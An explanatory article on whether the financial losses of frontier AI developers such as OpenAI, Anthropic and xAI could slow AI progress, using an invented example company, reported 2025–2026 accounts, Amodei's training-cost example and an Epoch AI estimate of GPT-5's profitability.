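# Do AI Companies' Financial Losses Limit How Fast Frontier AI Advances?

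## What does it mean to say that losses limit AI progress?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability available. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else, while Google and Meta train comparable models inside much larger businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for most of their existence, and investors have covered the difference. Since about 2023, investors, bankers and journalists have argued over how long that can last. Much of the money pays for compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Adding compute has been one of the most dependable ways to improve models, so if the losses ever made money scarce, AI might improve more slowly.

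### What a frontier developer buys and sells

Compute is a developer's largest purchase. The developer can buy chips and house them in its own data centres, or rent capacity from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet that builds and runs very large data centres. The developer also pays researchers and engineers, and it gets data by licensing text and images and by paying people to write and grade examples for the models to learn from.

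The same chips can be used for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Customers pay for inference. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. Many of its customers pay by the token, a small unit of text or code that the model reads or writes, and others pay a monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving those customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went into training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

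AI companies spend so much compute on work other than serving customers because larger models trained on more data have usually been more capable, and training them takes more computation. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and a team with more chips can try more ideas in a month. But algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, depends on people's ideas as well as compute, and it can continue, probably more slowly, when the stock of chips stops growing.

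### One invented company

Suppose a developer called Acme AI has the following year.

| Acme AI | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Inference for customers | −4 |
| Sales and administration | −2 |
| Research and development (training, experiments, researchers, data) | −9 |
| Operating loss | −5 |
| Accounting loss on convertible notes | −20 |
| Net loss | −25 |

After paying for inference, Acme keeps $6 billion of its $10 billion in revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60%. Its operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business, including research, exceeds revenue, is $5 billion. Without the $9 billion it spends on research, Acme would have an operating profit of $4 billion.

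The net loss is the final loss in the accounts, after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Acme once borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can swap for shares. Its shares have since risen, so the notes are worth more, and under accounting rules Acme books the rise as a loss of $20 billion, although no cash leaves the company. Net loss and operating loss can be very different in real accounts too. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million.

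A company can keep spending only while it has cash, and neither loss measures exactly how much cash it uses. In December Acme spends $3 billion on chips of its own. This is capital expenditure (capex), which means spending on long-lived assets. Accountants spread the cost over the years the chips will be in use, but the $3 billion leaves the bank at once. Free cash flow is the cash that operations generate minus capex. If the whole operating loss is cash, Acme's free cash flow is minus $8 billion, so its cash burn is $8 billion. With $16 billion in the bank, it can continue at this rate for two years.

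Acme's sales grew during the year, totaling $10 billion, with $1.5 billion in December alone. Twelve times December's sales gives a run rate of $18 billion, which Acme's executives will prefer to quote. Acme has also signed a compute commitment, a contract to buy or rent future capacity, which requires it to pay $12 billion a year for five years whether or not it uses the chips. Real contracts vary in how easily a company can leave them. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* notes that Anthropic can drop a lease with SpaceX on 90 days' notice starting in 2027, but must pay for other capacity even if it doesn't use it. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

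Without outside money, what Acme can spend next year depends on its revenue. If revenue triples to $30 billion at the same gross margin, and sales and administration cost $4 billion, Acme has $14 billion left for research, 56% more than before. That 56% is its self-financed growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can raise development spending from its own earnings. If revenue grows by only half, to $15 billion, and sales and administration cost $3 billion, Acme has $12 billion left for everything else. The compute contract takes all of it, leaving nothing for researchers' salaries. Much of the dispute about real developers is over which of these two years is more likely.

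### The argument in four links

People who expect losses to limit progress rarely spell out the whole chain. It runs like this:

1. Losses create a need for outside money. This is close to arithmetic. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by analysts at the bank HSBC, who had just added OpenAI's new cloud contracts with Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($38 billion) to their forecasts. They thought OpenAI would need at least another $207 billion to keep up with its growth plans. The contracts had brought in no new capital.
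2. That money can run short. Investors may lose patience, or the sums may outgrow what they are able to supply. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicted in January 2026 that OpenAI could run out of money "over the next 18 months", as Futurism reported. That deadline falls in mid-2027.
3. A shortage slows the growth of compute. A developer short of cash signs fewer contracts, and builders who doubt that it can pay start fewer data centres. The effect comes late: an AI data centre takes roughly two years to build, by the estimate of the investor David Cahn, in *AI in 2026*, so capacity that builders have already begun would keep arriving for a while.
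4. Slower compute growth slows capability gains. Models would still improve, but each step up in scale would come later than it otherwise would.

The chain is about growth, since a developer whose funding stays flat can keep renting roughly the same amount of compute and training models with it. The last three links are also matters of degree. A shortage might cut compute growth by 10% or by 90%, and algorithmic progress might make up for part of the reduction.

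### The opposing case

The other side argues that developers choose their losses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI made a profit on inference and would be a "very profitable company" if it didn't pay for training (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reported that the company expected to become highly profitable in 2030.

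*How to think about AI company finances*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), uses a coffee chain to show why growing losses can be a healthy sign. The first shop loses $5,500 in its first month and earns a small profit a year later. The owner then opens two more shops, and the company loses $10,500 in a month. A year later she opens another four, and it loses $14,500 in a month. Every shop follows the same path to profit, but the company's losses grow with each expansion. They end when the owner stops opening shops. On this view a new model is like a new shop, although a model is more likely than a shop to go out of date before it earns back its cost.

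Revenue is also rising fast. Anthropic took in about 14 times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. These results look much more like Acme's good year than its bad one.

Finally, some of the companies that develop or fund frontier AI are very rich. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of an AI sceptic's forecasts, lists 2025 operating profits of $143 billion at Microsoft, $129 billion at Alphabet and $83 billion at Meta. Such companies can train their own models out of earnings and buy stakes in developers that don't earn enough to fund their own training.

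Altman's point is a better argument that OpenAI can survive than that AI progress won't slow. If OpenAI can become profitable by cutting training, its creditors have less reason to worry. But training is what advances the frontier, so the cut would itself be the slowdown that pessimists predict. To answer the four-link argument, an optimist has to show that somebody will pay for training while its cost keeps growing. Rising revenue and rich backers are directly relevant to that.

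### Failure, slowdown and standstill

Writers on both sides often run three claims together: that a developer may fail, that progress may slow, and that progress may stop.

Suppose Acme goes bankrupt. The owner of the chips it rented looks for another company to rent them. Its researchers take jobs at rival firms, its customers switch to other models, and its creditors sell the models it has trained. Mallaby expected something like this for OpenAI. He thought a company such as Microsoft or Amazon would probably absorb it, and he wrote that its failure "wouldn't be an indictment of AI", as Newser quoted him. Max Woolf, a data scientist whom Simon Willison's Weblog quoted in May 2025, had argued similarly that language models may give investors a poor return and still be useful, so demand for them would outlive OpenAI.

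A failure could still slow progress in two ways. Acme's orders for future chips would disappear, and the total number of chips would grow more slowly unless someone else placed those orders. Lenders who lost money on Acme may also refuse to lend to its healthy rivals. The technology writer Ed Zitron expects the second effect to be overwhelming. His essay *The OpenAI Bubble*, in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, likened a collapse of OpenAI to that of Lehman Brothers, the bank whose failure in 2008 spread panic through the financial system. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) also thought a failure could discourage AI investment in the United States, but he called that effect temporary and unwarranted. Zitron and Smith disagree about how severe the contagion would be, which has to be argued separately because it doesn't follow from OpenAI's accounts.

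For AI progress to stop rather than slow down, researchers would have to stop finding better methods, and nobody could get a better model out of existing chips. A shortage of money does not cause either condition by itself. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* recounts that Zitron wrote in 2024 that generative AI was peaking. That was a claim about what the technology could do, and it proved wrong as models improved quickly over the next two years.

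Progress can also slow while every developer is solvent. In December 2025 Cahn forecast a year of delays for data centres. He thought the large technology companies had enough money, but worried that chip factories and the makers of generators and cooling units had not expanded fast enough to meet demand.

### The dispute up to 2025

Cahn, who works at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, had started the best-known version of the argument two years earlier. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he asked how much revenue AI would have to earn to justify the chips that companies were buying. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was on course to sell about $50 billion of them a year. He doubled that figure to cover the energy to run the chips, then doubled it again so that whoever used them could earn a 50% margin. Each year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200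 billion over their lifetime. Even with generous guesses about what the large technology companies would earn from AI, he found a shortfall of $125 billion. By June 2024, Nvidia's sales had grown so much that the same calculation gave $600 billion, with a shortfall of $500 billion. Sequoia published this update as *AI's $600B Question*.

Critics of Cahn's first essay had replied that chips were like railways, and that demand would follow once they were built. Cahn partly agreed, but he argued that a railway's owner can set prices because few tracks run between any two cities, whereas many firms rent out near-identical chips by the hour. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive, and Nvidia's next chip promised 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money. He therefore expected many investors to lose their stakes, but he thought the harm would fall "primarily to investors", because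 cheap surplus compute would help the companies that build on it. He offered the $600 billion figure as a warning about returns, not as a forecast of slower progress.

Zitron made a harsher case in 2025. In July, *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* compared $560 billion of capex by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla over two years with about $35 billion of AI revenue. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because chips keep earning revenue after the year they are bought. Later in the year, he argued in Where's Your Ed At that inference lost money and that its costs would not come down. If so, Acme's 60% gross margin was unrealistic and growth would deepen the losses. Anthropic's prospectus now allows a check on one developer. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later.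 Zitron had a point about how thin margins were at the time, but he was wrong that they couldn't improve.

*They Don't Have the Money* (Platformonomics, October 2025) makes a narrower criticism, that OpenAI's commitments were growing rapidly while its near-term funding was declining. This criticism doesn't depend on whether inference is profitable.

People most often answered Zitron by pointing to Amazon, which lost money for years while critics predicted its ruin. He replied that Amazon's cloud business, the usual example, met existing demand and cost very little by comparison. He calculated that even if Amazon had spent its entire 2014 level of capex on the cloud every year for ten years, the total would be $67.6 billion in today's money, less than its capex for 2024 alone.

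Lee's later version of the Amazon comparison is more careful because it includes a test of whether growth can end a company's losses. Amazon had a gross margin of 21% in 2001, so every sale brought it nearer to profit. MoviePass, a cinema subscription service whose chief executive also invoked Amazon, paid out $313 million for tickets in the first half of 2018 on $121 million of subscriptions, and more customers meant more losses. The test can't show whether investors will supply enough money in the meantime, and the precedents are not much help with that question. Deutsche Bank expected OpenAI to burn about $143 billion between 2024 and 2029, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization*. Uber burned about $18 billion over six years before its cash flow turned reliably positive, and Amazon needed about $1 billion.

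## How much money are the frontier developers losing?

Forecasts of cash burn like Deutsche Bank's had to rely on leaks and guesswork, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published accounts. Better figures became available in 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the Financial Times independently verified. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February, and SpaceX filed a prospectus in May. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

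Auditors have checked OpenAI's figures for the two full years. US rules also require an audit of the full-year figures in a prospectus, but not of quarterly or half-year figures. OpenAI's 2026 figures are weaker evidence because they come from material the company showed investors, which reporters either saw or heard about from unnamed people.

All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. A minus sign in the cash column means that money flowed out.

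| | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Cash flow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 (5.1 attributable to the company) | — | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 60.4 (38.5 attributable to the company) | about −8 | Audited accounts, leaked; cash flow from press reports |
| OpenAI, Jan–Sep 2026 | about 22 | about 28, without stock pay | — | −45 expected for the full year | Investor documents and unnamed sources |
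| Anthropic, 2024 | under 0.5 | — | — | — | Public filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 2.1 (Jan–Jun) | 13 (Jan–Jun) | −1.5 (Jan–Jun, before capex) | Public filing; half-year figures unaudited |
| Anthropic, Jan–Sep 2026 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 80.7 (Jan–Jun) | +3.9 (Jan–Jun, before capex) | Company disclosures, unaudited |
| xAI, 2024 | — | 1.6 | only for SpaceX as a whole | only for SpaceX as a whole | Public filing |
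| xAI, 2025 | — | 6.4 | only for SpaceX as a whole | only for SpaceX as a whole | Public filing |
| xAI, Apr–Sep 2026 | 10.1 | 1.3 (Apr–Jun) | only for SpaceX as a whole | only for SpaceX as a whole | Public filing, unaudited |

Some of these entries come from adding or subtracting reported figures. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives Anthropic's total revenue for 2023 to 2025 as $5.0 billion, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* gives $4.59 billion for 2025 alone, which leaves less than half a billion for the two earlier years. The OpenAI row for 2026 starts from first-quarter figures that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites from The Information. Revenue was about $5.7 billion and the operating margin was about −122%, which means a loss of roughly $7 billion. The xAI rows cover SpaceX's whole AI business, which also includes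 the social network X and a data-centre rental operation.

### Three figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss

Press reports have put OpenAI's loss for 2025 at $38.5 billion, $20.92 billion and $8 billion. The middle figure is the operating loss. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, including $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on the direct cost of its sales, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. Half of that spending, $17.2 billion, was for services from Microsoft.

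OpenAI booked a further loss of $41.55 billion because investors' claims on its shares had become more valuable. Some of these claims were interests that could be converted into shares, and others were warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Like the loss on Acme's convertible notes, this was a paper loss. JBizNews' *OpenAI Lost Nearly $39 Billion Last Year* calls it a one-time charge and links it to OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. Smaller items, such as interest on its bank balance, reduced the total loss by about $2 billion, leaving a net loss of $60.35 billion.

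The $38.5 billion in the headlines is smaller because OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of the net loss to noncontrolling interests, meaning outsiders who own part of a business that the company controls. This divides the loss among owners but doesn't change what OpenAI spent. Zitron wrote that he could not tell how OpenAI calculated the equivalent deduction for 2024.

So the $38.5 billion figure is a poor measure for questions about funding, because it includes a large paper loss and leaves out part of the real one. It also exaggerates how fast losses are growing. The loss attributable to the company rose from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.53 billion in 2025, which Zitron describes as "nearly 8X". Over the same period, the operating loss grew to 2.4 times its 2024 level, while revenue grew to 3.5 times. OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.37 to $1.60.

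The $8 billion figure is the hardest to trace. It goes back to the Financial Times, but writers who repeat it disagree about what it measures. JBizNews describes it as the loss without the conversion charge and other one-time items. Virtual Uncle's *OpenAI "Lost" $38.5 Billion Last Year*, a weaker source, describes it as the cash loss, which excludes costs that involved no payment. Subtracting the whole $41.55 billion charge from the $38.53 billion loss would leave a profit of $3 billion, so the arithmetic doesn't show which description is right.

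The cash explanation fits better. To get from an operating loss of $20.9 billion to a cash loss of $8 billion, OpenAI would need about $13 billion of costs that it did not pay in cash that year. These could include employees' pay in shares and unpaid bills, such as the $3.64 billion OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of December. OpenAI's earlier forecast also supports this explanation. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI showed investors documents with expected spending of about $22 billion against sales of $13 billion, a loss of $9 billion. Sales came in as forecast, but audited costs were $12 billion higher. Either OpenAI overspent by that much in half a year, or the forecast left out non-cash costs, in which case the $9 billion forecast and the $8 billion result probably measure the same thing.

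### Anthropic's $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was twice OpenAI's headline loss for all of 2025, although Anthropic came close to breaking even on operations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that $72.4 billion of the net loss came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $16.3 billion. The remaining loss of about $7.7 billion also lies outside operations, among items such as interest and other financing costs, so Anthropic did not spend it on building or selling models.

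The revaluation is so large because Anthropic's valuation rose so fast. Investors valued the company at $170 billion in September 2025, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahawatungu. Earlier rises had led to similar charges. By June 2026, Anthropic had lost $132.9 billion since its founding, including $113.2 billion from such charges, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

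Mowshowitz doubts that the charge has a simple interpretation. It is a real cost in one sense, because the noteholders will own shares worth far more than they lent, and that value comes out of the other shareholders' stakes. But Anthropic doesn't need to raise money to cover it. He suggests treating the notes as if the holders had already converted them into shares. After the actual conversion, further rises in the share price won't cause this kind of loss.

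Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 despite its net loss, after consuming $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Part of the difference comes from costs that use no cash. Excluding stock-based pay and non-cash donations, which totaled $2.3 billion, Anthropic's operating loss becomes a $1.6 billion profit. The remaining $2.3 billion between that profit and the operating cash flow could come, for example, from interest received, customers who pay in advance, or suppliers Anthropic had not yet paid. Free cash flow was at most $3.9 billion, because operating cash flow does not subtract capital expenditures.

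Anthropic's results also improved sharply within the half-year. It earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which, given the half-year total, means it lost about $1.7 billion in the first. Anthropic nevertheless warned investors in the prospectus to expect rising costs and continued losses.

### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million. Its revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian-language summary of OpenAI's and Anthropic's results.

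In November, OpenAI told investors that its revenue had grown by about half in three months, to $10 billion. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Three weeks later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cited a Financial Times figure of about $13.5 billion for the same quarter.

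The two figures differ by $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, which accounting rules count as a cost because they give employees part of the company. The $13.5 billion loss includes that cost, while the $10.9 billion "adjusted" loss leaves it out. The adjusted figure is closer to the amount of cash OpenAI lost, though companies also like to quote adjusted figures because they look better.

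Jin set the $10.9 billion beside Anthropic's $567 million, and so did several other reports. That comparison mixes the two measures, because Anthropic's $567 million includes stock pay. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 15%, which works out at a profit of about $2.5 billion. (Bloomberg had earlier given 11%, according to thezvi, which would make it about $1.8 billion.) Like for like, the quarter looks roughly like this:

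| July–September 2026, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 17.0 |
| Operating result without stock pay | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Operating result with stock pay | −13.5 | −0.6 |

Each company defines "adjusted" its own way, and Anthropic's figure also excludes non-cash donations, so the middle row is only approximate. On either basis, Anthropic's result for the quarter was about $13 billion better than OpenAI's. Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's loss that quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

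The revenue figures are harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through Amazon's marketplace and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. For some such sales, OpenAI counts only the $80 it receives. The method changes revenue and every percentage based on it, but not the loss in dollars.

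OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% between the second and third quarters, meaning that its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. But revenue grew so fast that the total loss, which OpenAI's funders have to cover, still rose by $0.8 billion.

### xAI's losses inside SpaceX

SpaceX reported that its AI division lost $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The division lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. At that rate it would lose about $5 billion a year, so the losses seem to have stopped growing.

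Grok may not account for much of the improvement. The division's revenue rose from about $2.6 billion in the second quarter (Bonifacic, 2026, *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*) to $7.56 billion in the third. Most of the third-quarter revenue came from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Under a contract that SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic's rent alone would make up about half of the division's third-quarter revenue, so one frontier developer's spending on compute is helping to reduce another's loss.

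The operating loss also leaves out most of what SpaceX is spending on AI. The AI division's capex was $15.83 billion in the quarter when it lost $1.26 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and $16.44 billion in the next quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). SpaceX owns its chips and data centres, so their cost enters its operating results gradually. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so that cost enters their operating results as they use it. xAI can therefore need far more cash than Anthropic when both report an operating loss of $1 billion.

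SpaceX as a whole burned $16 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. In the third quarter it reported net income of $4.4 billion but had capex of $19.6 billion, more than four times that profit. Its satellite-internet business, Starlink, earned $1.7 billion from operations in the second quarter, which covers some, but far from all, of the AI spending.

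### How much cash do they have to raise?

A loss matters to the four-link argument only if somebody has to cover it with new money, so the right measure is cash burn. Cash burn excludes revaluations and pay in shares, which need no new money, and includes capex, which does need new money but is mostly left out of the operating loss. The developers differ even more in cash burn than in losses.

The estimate of OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 more than tripled in about a year. In November 2025 it was $14 billion, with a total of $115 billion expected up to 2029, according to DonanımHaber. By December 2026 OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion that year, Dina writes, citing The Information. This was about 80% more than OpenAI had previously forecast, so there must have been an intermediate forecast of about $25 billion.

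If the fourth quarter of 2026 resembles the third, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the year will be about $39 billion, roughly $6 billion less than its cash burn. Capex or advance payments for compute could explain the difference. In 2025, OpenAI burned much less than its operating loss, if the $8 billion figure does measure cash. An estimate of OpenAI's funding needs based on its operating loss could therefore be too high or too low.

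OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. With a month of 2026 left, the $45 billion burn for that year is nearly final, but the 2027 forecast depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue reached only $90 billion and costs stayed the same, the burn would be $55 billion. The actual increase would be smaller, because serving fewer customers would use less compute.

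In July 2026, OpenAI prepared a presentation that forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, the years from 2028 to 2030 account for $193 billion of it, or about $64 billion a year. The total may be out of date, because OpenAI appears to have raised its estimate for 2026 since then. The forecast's pattern over time is at least consistent with OpenAI's 2025 plan, reported by Fortune, which projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, two years before the company expected to make a profit.

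Anthropic has used far less money than OpenAI. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and lenders and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. The difference, $9.4 billion, is what it had used in five years, including capital expenditure. OpenAI burns that much in about eleven weeks at its 2026 rate.

SpaceX burned cash faster than OpenAI in the second quarter, and it expects capex to stay near its third-quarter level. But SpaceX has a profitable satellite business and customers who rent its chips, and it held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). If Grok failed, SpaceX would still own its data centres and could rent them out. OpenAI has less to fall back on if its models don't earn enough.

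The argument that losses create a need for outside money is therefore strong for OpenAI but so far weak for Anthropic. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, while Anthropic's operations brought in cash in the first half, so it is too broad to claim that AI companies in general are losing too much to continue. Anthropic's advantage may not last. Its prospectus warned that it might need more financing "sooner than expected". It raised more than $100 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. It did not need that money to cover past losses, but its contracts for future compute total hundreds of billions of dollars.

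## Do the losses come from selling models or from building the next ones?

A developer can lose money by selling its models for less than they cost to run or, even if its sales are profitable, by spending more than it earns from them on models it hasn't released yet. Acme AI, the invented company, lost money because of its research. If inference had cost it $12 billion on its $10 billion of sales, Acme would have lost 20 cents on every dollar of sales before paying for any research, and doubling its sales would have doubled that $2 billion loss.

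To stop losing money, a company that sells its models below cost has to raise prices or find cheaper ways to run them, whereas a company that loses money on research can do less of it, which slows its progress.

### Amodei's example

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the losses on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. He imagined a developer that trains a model for $100 million in 2023, another for $1 billion in 2024 and another for $10 billion in 2025. Each model goes on sale the year after it is trained and brings in twice what it cost.

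| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cost of training the next model | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| Company's result for the year | −100 | −800 | −8,000 |

The company loses more money each year, even though its 2023 model made a profit of $100 million and its 2024 model made $1 billion. The losses arise because the company has to pay for each model before that model earns anything, and each model costs ten times as much as the last.

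Amodei called the example "cartoonish", and it leaves out the cost of inference. When Collison suggested that real models earned back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei wouldn't make a specific claim and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model. In February 2026, he gave a version on the Dwarkesh Podcast that included inference. In that version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the model's successor.

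He saw two ways for the losses to end. The first was that training costs might reach a ceiling, so the developer would collect the revenue from a very large model without paying for one ten times larger. In the first example, if the developer spent $10 billion again in 2026, a $10 billion profit would follow the $8 billion loss, because the 2025 model would bring in $20 billion. The second was that models might stop improving. The developer would then take a one-time loss on a last, very expensive model that earned nothing extra, and the business would return to its earlier size.

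Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the example assumes every model earns about twice its cost and customers value each improvement enough to keep that ratio constant as the cost rises tenfold. He adds that the revenue may never arrive if a free, open-source model reaches similar performance six months later. Amodei expected customers to pay because drug companies often told him that a model at the level of a good PhD student was worth about ten times as much to them as one at the level of a good undergraduate. That is a seller's impression of what buyers would pay, and it covers only one step up in ability.

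### How fast can a developer grow on its own earnings?

Amodei's example contains a general rule. Suppose a model costs *C* to develop and, over its commercial life, brings in *r* × *C* after the developer has paid for inference and the other costs of selling it. The next model costs *g* × *C*. The developer then has *r* × *C* to spend and needs *g* × *C*, so it is short by

(*g* − *r*) × *C*.

If the next model costs *g* times as much as the last one, there is a shortfall only when *g* is larger than *r*, and somebody else has to supply the difference. The self-financed growth rate is therefore *r* − 1 per generation. Acme's rate of 56% in its good year corresponds to an *r* of 1.56.

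In Amodei's first example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10. The shortfall is eight times the cost of the previous model, so outsiders pay for 80% of every new one. As long as *r* and *g* stay the same, the company needs ten times as much outside money for each generation as for the last. Every model is profitable because *r* is above 1, but its revenue covers the cost of the next model only when *r* is at least *g*.

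How fast a developer can increase its spending each year also depends on how quickly the money comes back. If each model returns twice its cost within six months, the developer can double its spending every six months and so quadruple it each year. If the same return takes two years, spending can rise by only about 41% a year. A developer with savings can increase spending faster than this until the savings run out.

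A developer also can't choose *g* freely. If it doubles its spending while a rival increases its spending tenfold, the rival will probably have the better model, customers will leave, and *r* will fall. Competition can therefore push a developer to increase spending faster than its earnings allow, even when it would be profitable if all developers slowed down.

### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

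Amodei's numbers were invented, and Altman made a similar claim for OpenAI without giving figures that outsiders could check. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-5. All three work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company reviewed the study.

OpenAI doesn't report costs for each model, so the researchers counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They relied on press reports about OpenAI's finances and on statements by its staff.

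| | $ billion | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 | Steady growth from just over $1 billion a month in July to about $1.7 billion in December |
| Inference | 4 | Reported inference spending for 2025, in proportion to revenue |
| Staff who run and sell the models | 1 | 40% of the pay of about 3,500 employees, mostly in shares |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | Reported spending for 2024, scaled up with revenue |
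| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 | Spending for 2024, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |

Subtracting only inference leaves about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. To see how much this depended on their guesses, the researchers repeatedly drew each uncertain figure at random from a plausible range. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in 90% of the results. When they subtracted all the costs in the table, OpenAI roughly broke even. The median result was a loss of 5% of revenue, and 90% of the results fell between a loss of 30% and a profit of 10%.

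These margins leave out the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. At the reported rate of about 20%, which neither company has confirmed, the payment would have been $1.2 billion over the period. Sevilla and colleagues excluded it because they saw it as a way for the two companies to divide profits, with little connection to the cost of running a model. With the payment included, OpenAI probably lost money even before counting research spending.

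The development cost is harder to estimate. The researchers put OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 at about $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for compute and $4.6 billion for staff. But it's unclear how much of that to attribute to GPT-5. OpenAI learned how to train models to reason through its work on earlier models such as o1, many experiments failed, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help with GPT-6. The researchers counted only the spending between the release of o3 on 16 April and the release of GPT-5 in August, which they estimated at $5 billion.

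That gives $2 billion of gross profit against $5 billion of development cost, or an *r* of 0.4, so OpenAI's own earnings could have paid for a successor that cost two-fifths as much as GPT-5. This estimate is also generous, because gross profit doesn't subtract the cost of sales staff and marketing. When Sevilla and colleagues subtracted those costs, almost no profit was left.

One reason for the low figure is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. At a gross profit of $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion, or somewhat less with rising revenue. The researchers also tried a longer period that included three months of GPT-5.2. Gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but they estimated that OpenAI had spent at least two more months' research money on GPT-5.2, raising the development cost to more than $7 billion.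 They thought another three months of sales might have covered the difference. Whether a family of models earns back its development cost therefore depends heavily on how long it keeps its customers.

### Free users and audited accounts

In March 2026, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs because of new information. They also lowered their estimate of marketing costs by excluding the compute that OpenAI uses to serve people who don't pay.

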